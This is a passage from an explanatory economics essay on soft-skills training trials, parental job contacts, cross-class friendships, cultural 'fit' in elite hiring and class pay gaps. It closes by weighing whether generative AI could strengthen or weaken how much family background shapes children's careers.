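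The trained women were no more likely to leave than others, although in a market where employers compete for good workers, the firm would have had to share more of the gain to keep them. Adhvaryu and colleagues argue that other employers do not offer more for these skills because they cannot see them when they hire. A woman can show a new employer in a few minutes that she has learned to use a new type of machine, but she cannot easily show that her old production line ran better because of her.

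The trial makes a stronger case for employers to offer the course than for workers to take it. Each woman spent about 40 hours of her own time on the course. If she valued those hours at her usual wage, a 0.5% pay rise would take roughly three years to make up for them. The course would probably be worth more to someone whose pay depends on results, such as a saleswoman on commission, or to someone who can prove the improvement to another employer. It might also be worth more in a country with less rigid pay.

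A trial in Chile shows that much shorter courses can work, at least for a while. Adhvaryu and colleagues studied a large retailer where sales staff and managers had training in communication and leadership one day a week for five weeks. They found that sales rose by about 12% for up to three months, although some of the extra sales may have come from competitors.

### Courses for job seekers and young children

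Most other trials of soft skills courses have involved people who were unemployed or too young to work. These trials can show whether a course helps people find jobs, but not whether it makes them better at those jobs.

Soft skills training has had mixed results for job seekers. In Jordan, Matthew Groh and colleagues offered a soft skills course to young women leaving community college and found no clear effect on employment. Such a course may do little for people whose main difficulty is a shortage of jobs or employers' reluctance to hire them. In Colombia, Felipe Barrera-Osorio, Adriana Kugler and Mikko Silliman randomly assigned applicants to vocational courses that emphasized either technical or social skills. Vocational training improved people's chances of formal employment. The technical courses had better results at first, but the difference disappeared within a year. This is more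 encouraging for social skills than the Jordanian result, but the Colombian trainees also learned a trade, so the study does not show what a course in social skills alone would achieve.

Adhvaryu and colleagues also cite experiments in which home visits and good preschools improved young children's soft skills. In one, health workers in Jamaica visited the mothers of undernourished toddlers and encouraged them to play and talk with their children. Paul Gertler and colleagues later found that these children earned more as young adults than similar children whose mothers were not visited. The visits also improved cognitive skills, so the extra earnings cannot be credited to social skills alone. The families were also very disadvantaged, so we should not expect the same benefit for children of professional parents who already talk to them a lot.

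Some models of child development imply that noncognitive skills are harder to change later, especially in people who have few of them, because early skills make later learning easier. The Indian trial partly contradicts this, since the women whom supervisors had rated lowest for leadership before the course gained most from it. But only women in the higher technical grades gained, and they were more likely to share an operation with others.

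There is less evidence on ordinary schools. Adhvaryu and colleagues suggest that Indian schools neglect teamwork because they concentrate on rote learning. They point out that teachers in richer countries use group work more, but the correlation across 38 countries is only 0.18. Even a stronger correlation would not show that group work makes people productive, because rich countries also have smaller classes and better-paid teachers.

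### If everyone took the course

A trial can make training look better than it is if trained people take jobs from untrained ones. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, so each has a 20% chance. Twenty of them take a course that raises their chance to 30%, and they get six of the jobs. The other 80 share the remaining 14, so their chance falls to 17.5%. A researcher who compares the two groups will conclude that the course raised employment by 12.5 percentage points, even though only 20 people still have jobs. If all 100 take the course, everyone's chance is 20% again.

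To detect displacement, researchers need to look at untrained people in places where others were trained. The Indian study did this by comparing production lines. The untrained women's output rose too, which is the opposite of displacement. Trained women also gained more when they worked with other trained women. In this kind of work, the total benefit could therefore grow if everyone took the course, at least until the lines had no more bottlenecks to remove.

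If every factory trained its staff, output would rise but pay might not, because competition between factories could pass much of the gain to the clothing brands that buy from them, or to shoppers. An individual worker would also have less reason to pay for the course herself, since she gets most of the improvement in output by working next to people who have taken it. And if a factory needs only a fixed number of senior operators, the trained women's higher promotion rate would disappear once all their colleagues had the same training.

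## Family contacts and class background

Parents can also help their children's careers without making them more skilled. They may recommend a son to their own employer, or bring up a daughter with the accent, hobbies and tastes that bank recruiters like. If AI makes it harder to judge applicants from their written applications, these advantages could matter more.

### Working for a parent's employer

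Staiger (2025), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers and the Earnings of Young Workers*, linked American census and pay records for people who were due to finish high school between 2000 and 2013. By age 30, 29% had worked for the same employer as a parent at least once. About 5% had their first stable job at a parent's employer. That share was 7% for those whose parents were in the top 1% of earners and 2% for those with parents in the bottom 1%.

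A parent and child might work for the same firm only because they live in the same town and have similar skills. To check this, Staiger looked at parents who changed employers around the time their child started work. Children were five times as likely to start work at a firm their parent had joined two or three years earlier as at one their parent would join two or three years later. This suggests that about 80% of those who work for a parent's employer got the job through the connection.

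The effect on pay is harder to measure, because young people with poor alternatives rely more on their parents. People without a degree were almost twice as likely to start at a parent's employer as their siblings with degrees. Staiger therefore compared children whose parents worked for the same firm but who started work at different times, some when the firm was hiring more than others in its local industry and some when it was hiring less. When the firm's hiring rate was 10 percentage points higher, these children were 2.2 points more likely to start there, and the logarithm of their average starting pay was 0.0047 higher. If the whole pay increase came from the extra children the firm hired, each gained 0.0047/0.022, or about 0.21 in log pay, which means 24% higher pay. A separate comparison of young workers who lost their jobs in the same mass layoff gave 23%.

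Young people who worked for a parent's employer earned more because they got into firms that pay everyone more, not because they got better positions within those firms. The gain came largely from young people getting better-paid blue-collar jobs instead of unskilled service work, so blue-collar workers were the main beneficiaries. But the pay gain was more than twice as large for children of parents in the top 40% of earners as for those in the bottom 40%. Staiger calculates that if nobody worked for a parent's employer, the link between parents' earnings and their children's earnings in first jobs would be 12% weaker, or 8% weaker on the most cautious assumptions.

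Canadian research also finds that this kind of help is common and increases with parents' earnings. In *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers*, Corak and Piraino (2011) found that about 40% of young men had at some time worked for an employer that had also employed their father. This was most common among sons of the very highest earners.

In Sweden, less educated young people relied most on their parents to find work. *When Strong Ties are Strong* (Kramarz and Skans, 2013) studied people who finished their education between 1988 and 1995. Of those who left after compulsory school, 14% found their first stable job at a parent's workplace, compared with 3.2% of university graduates. The paper also compared young people with classmates who had studied the same subject at the same school. Having a parent at a workplace made a young person more likely to start there, but not at the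 firm's other sites, and not if the parent had already left. Inherited skills would not explain this pattern, because they would be just as useful at the firm's other sites.

These Swedish recruits started on lower pay than comparable newcomers, but caught up within about three years. This is compatible with the American gain of 24%, because someone can earn less than other newcomers at a good firm and still earn more than they would have elsewhere.

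Kramarz and Skans argue that a parent's record helps employers judge young people about whom they know little. Parents mattered more when the child had poor grades or a less specialised education, and when the parent was well paid and had worked at the firm for a long time. They also cite a study in which people hired through former colleagues had weaker formal qualifications but better scores on ability tests. Hiring through contacts can therefore be informative as well as unfair. This evidence is the best support for the idea that employers will use contacts more if applications become less informative, but it predates generative AI and applies mainly to people with little education. University graduates can still show employers a degree and grades, which a chatbot cannot produce.

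### Friends in other classes

Contacts outside the family may matter too. In *Social capital I*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) used data on 72.2 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44. They ranked people by social and economic status, using information such as education and average neighbourhood income. People in the bottom half had 39% of their friends in the top half, compared with 71% for people in the top half.

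Children from poor families had higher incomes as adults in counties where lower-status people had more friends of higher status (correlation 0.65). In Minneapolis, where 49% of lower-status people's friends were of higher status, children from low-income families reached the 43rd percentile of household income on average by about age 35. In Indianapolis, where the share was 32%, they reached the 34th. Volunteering and membership of civic organisations were only weakly related to the children's later incomes.

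This correlation does not show that the friendships raised incomes, because counties with more mixed friendships may also have better schools or more good jobs. Friends might also help by raising a child's ambitions, without recommending anyone for a job.

An older natural experiment suggests that mixing people is not always enough. Michelman, Price and Zimmerman (2021), in *Old Boys' Clubs and Upward Mobility Among the Educational Elite*, studied Harvard students of the 1920s and 1930s. They found that students from prestigious private schools dominated the exclusive clubs, which had almost no ethnic minority members or top academic performers, and that club members earned 32% more than other students. That gap could reflect the members' family money and connections as well as the clubs.

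Harvard's room assignments were partly random, so some students lived near more high-status peers. Having more of these peers nearby greatly increased private school students' chances of joining a club and of having a career in finance, but the effect on everyone else was zero or negative. Harvard admits very different students now, but the link between exclusive clubs and finance careers lasted throughout the twentieth century. Michelman and colleagues conclude that elite universities need to pay attention to social integration as well as academic performance.

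### Manner and taste

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the term "cultural capital" for the knowledge, tastes and manners that people acquire largely at home and that help them get into good schools and jobs. Someone who grew up among professionals may know without thinking how to talk to a law partner, what to wear and which hobbies to mention. Bourdieu called this capital because people can convert it into money. It differs from social skill, because a person can be excellent at understanding others without knowing which hobbies to mention. A taste is an advantage only if the person making the decision shares or admires it.

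*Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012) shows how this works in American investment banks, law firms and consulting firms, where pay could put a new graduate in the top 10% of household incomes. Between 2006 and 2008, Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring and spent nine months in one firm's recruiting department. More than half of the interviewees ranked "fit" as the most important criterion at the interview stage, above analytical thinking and communication. Fit meant similarity to existing staff in hobbies, background and self-presentation. The interviewees judged skill with clients separately, under "polish".

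About four fifths of Rivera's interviewees used some version of what they called the "airplane test" of whether they would enjoy being stranded at an airport with the applicant. Rivera also showed them invented résumés, including one for "Blake", who rowed and played lacrosse and squash. Because of these sports, a hiring manager at a law firm that prided itself on being "scrappy" rejected him and a manager at a traditional investment bank chose him. At the firm where Rivera worked, a real candidate who had done well on the business problem did not get a second interview after a manager argued that he was "too intellectual", with a love of eighteenth-century literature and avant-garde film.

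Fit is therefore more than a preference for upper-class applicants. But sports such as squash are more common in well-off families, and Rivera told Kellogg Insight that interviewers who felt "chemistry" with a candidate often meant that they had a similar background. The study does not measure how much class changes an applicant's chances. These firms recruited mainly at elite universities, so most people from working-class families would never have reached the interview.

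### The class pay gap

Class background still matters after people get good jobs. Laurison and Friedman (2017), in *The class origin pay gap*, used Britain's Labour Force Survey to compare people in higher managerial and professional jobs in 2014. Those whose parents had working-class jobs earned 17% less than those whose parents had been managers or professionals at that level. The gap fell to 9–10% when the researchers allowed for education, time in the job, firm size and other measured differences.

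Part of the explained half of the gap comes from the kinds of top jobs people get. About 18% of people in top jobs grew up working class, but only 5% of doctors and about 10% of chief executives did. People from privileged families are also more likely to work in London and in large firms, where pay is higher.

Other researchers also find a class pay gap among otherwise similar people. The Social Mobility Commission's *Social Mobility, the Class Pay Gap and Intergenerational Worklessness* compares British professionals with the same education, occupation and experience. Times Higher Education's *Graduates from deprived backgrounds ‘earn less with same degree’* (2026) describes a Resolution Foundation study that compares 520,000 graduates in England by whether they had received free school meals. Laurison and Friedman (2024), in *The Class Ceiling In The United States*, repeat their comparison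 for American professionals and managers.

| Source | Overall yearly gap | Gap among similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Laurison and Friedman, Britain | 17% | 9–10% |
| Social Mobility Commission, Britain | £6,800 | £2,242 |
| Times Higher Education, graduates in England | £7,590 (13%) | Almost £3,000, at the same companies |
| Laurison and Friedman, United States | Almost $20,000 | About $11,700 |

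The size of the remaining gap depends on which people are compared. Comparing people at the same company leaves out any advantage that well-off graduates have in getting into the best-paying companies. The Labour Force Survey does not measure social skill, which parents partly pass on, so some of the remaining gap could reflect real differences in how people do the job rather than discrimination.

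Laurison and Friedman suggest several other causes, including contacts, cultural capital and prejudice. Some parents can also pay for housing in London while their children do unpaid internships. People from working-class families may choose less lucrative specialties, in some cases because nobody told them how much pay varies within a profession. The survey cannot show how much each cause contributes. The pay gap is largest in central London, at about £10,500 a year, mainly because of banking and finance. Rivera found that "fit" mattered a great deal to American employers in that industry, so cultural capital is plausibly part of the explanation.

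### Could AI make family background matter more?

The pessimistic argument is that AI makes written applications less informative, so employers turn to referrals and interviews, which favour people with the right contacts and manner. Some steps of this argument have much better evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI makes written applications less informative | Strong for short coding jobs on Freelancer.com, mixed elsewhere |
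| Employers rely more on referrals and live interviews | Little so far; freelance clients relied more on reviews |
| Contacts and a shared background help applicants | Good, but from before generative AI |
| Applicants from well-off families benefit most | True of parents' employers in the United States; in Sweden, less educated people relied on parents most |
| Children's earnings follow their parents' more closely | Inference |

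The argument probably applies least to the firms Rivera studied. They already selected applicants by university, grades and extracurricular activities, and gave interviews more weight than résumés in their final decisions. Letters had no influence there, so AI-written letters can hardly change whom these firms hire. The effect could be larger at ordinary employers that used to give an unknown applicant a chance because of a good letter.

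Even if contacts became much more important, the direct effect on persistence might be modest. If AI doubled the share of young Americans who start at a parent's employer, at every level of parental income, and the pay gain from starting there stayed the same, persistence in first-job earnings would rise from about 0.136 to 0.152 on Staiger's figures. If one parent earned 10% more than another, their child would then earn about 1.5% more in a first job, instead of 1.4%. The total effect could be larger, because this calculation leaves out friends, other relatives and the advantages of a privileged manner.

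A shortage of jobs for beginners could also make family contacts more valuable, even if employers can still learn something from written applications. Kramarz and Skans found that parents mattered more in years of high unemployment. Their data include the early 1990s, when Swedish youth unemployment rose from below 5% to over 20%. Employment of young Americans has already fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, although it is not certain that AI is the cause.

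But a parent can help only if the employer is hiring. Staiger's method relies on this, because children were less likely to join a parent's firm when it took on fewer people. If law firms stop recruiting juniors while builders keep hiring, an electrician may be able to find her son a job when a lawyer cannot. Contacts would then help some working-class families more than professional ones, and could reduce persistence. This is also an inference, but it has at least as much support as the pessimistic one.

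### How outsiders could gain

AI could teach people from poorer families some of what well-off children learn at home. A student whose parents never went to university can ask a chatbot which medical specialties pay best, how people dress at a bank and what an interviewer means by "Tell me about yourself". She can rehearse her answers as often as she likes. AI assistants have helped the weakest customer service agents most, and ChatGPT made it easier to recognise the expertise of writers from non-English-speaking countries. It is reasonable to expect similar gains for people who lack confidence or professional contacts, but these studies did not compare people by class.

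Coaching can teach applicants the rules, but it can't give them ten years of squash or a friend at the firm. Rivera cites research by Michèle Lamont to support the idea that cultural qualities matter more when candidates differ little in quality. If AI helps everyone prepare well, interviewers may see fewer differences between candidates and give more weight to fit. Well-off applicants can use AI and also pay for human coaches.

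Structured interviews are more promising because they leave less room for this kind of judgement. When an AI conducts the interview from a fixed guide, the applicant and interviewer cannot bond over a shared hometown or sport. In the Philippine hiring experiment, recruiters relied less on the interview and more on a language test when AI did the interviewing. That would help an outsider who tests well, although language tests can also favour people from educated families. However, the jobs were in call centres, not in the elite firms where fit matters most.

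AI could also make expertise cheap for people who have no professionals in the family. Someone starting a business might get from a chatbot the basic legal and financial advice that others get from a relative who is a lawyer or an accountant. Investors and large clients may still prefer people they know, so cheap advice would help most where customers care mainly about price and results.

Finally, some privileged families may have less to pass on. Cowen expects many successful consultants and law partners to lose most of their income, and an elite degree would be worth less if it mainly led to such jobs. But the children of these families would still have savings, contacts and a confident manner, and Cowen also expects charisma and looks to become more valuable. Families that lose income because AI makes analysis cheaper could therefore recover part of it through the way their children present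 themselves.

### Why the data will take years

No data yet show that AI has changed persistence, and it would be surprising if they did this early. Staiger's records end in 2018. The children whose incomes Chetty and colleagues used were born between 1978 and 1983, and the graduates in the Resolution Foundation study were born between 1986 and 1989. All of them had started their careers before ChatGPT appeared.

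Researchers usually wait until people are in their thirties to measure their earnings, because early earnings are a poor guide to later ones. Someone who was 18 when ChatGPT appeared will not turn 30 until 2034. First-job earnings also miss a large part of persistence, because they cover only people who have found steady work. In Staiger's data, persistence is 0.136 in first jobs, but 0.482 at about age 30 when the calculation includes people with no earnings. If AI made it harder for poor families' children to find steady work, a study of first-job pay could miss most of the harm.

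Even in the 2030s, researchers will have to separate the effects of AI from those of changes in education, housing costs and remote work. They could compare children who entered occupations with different exposure to AI, but family background also affects which occupation a child chooses.

Researchers could test some parts of the argument much sooner. By linking payroll records to family records, they could see within a few years whether more young people are starting at a parent's employer, and whether the increase is larger in occupations that used to rely on written applications. Employers could also record how applicants heard about the job and what work their parents did, then compare which applicants pass human, structured and AI interviews.
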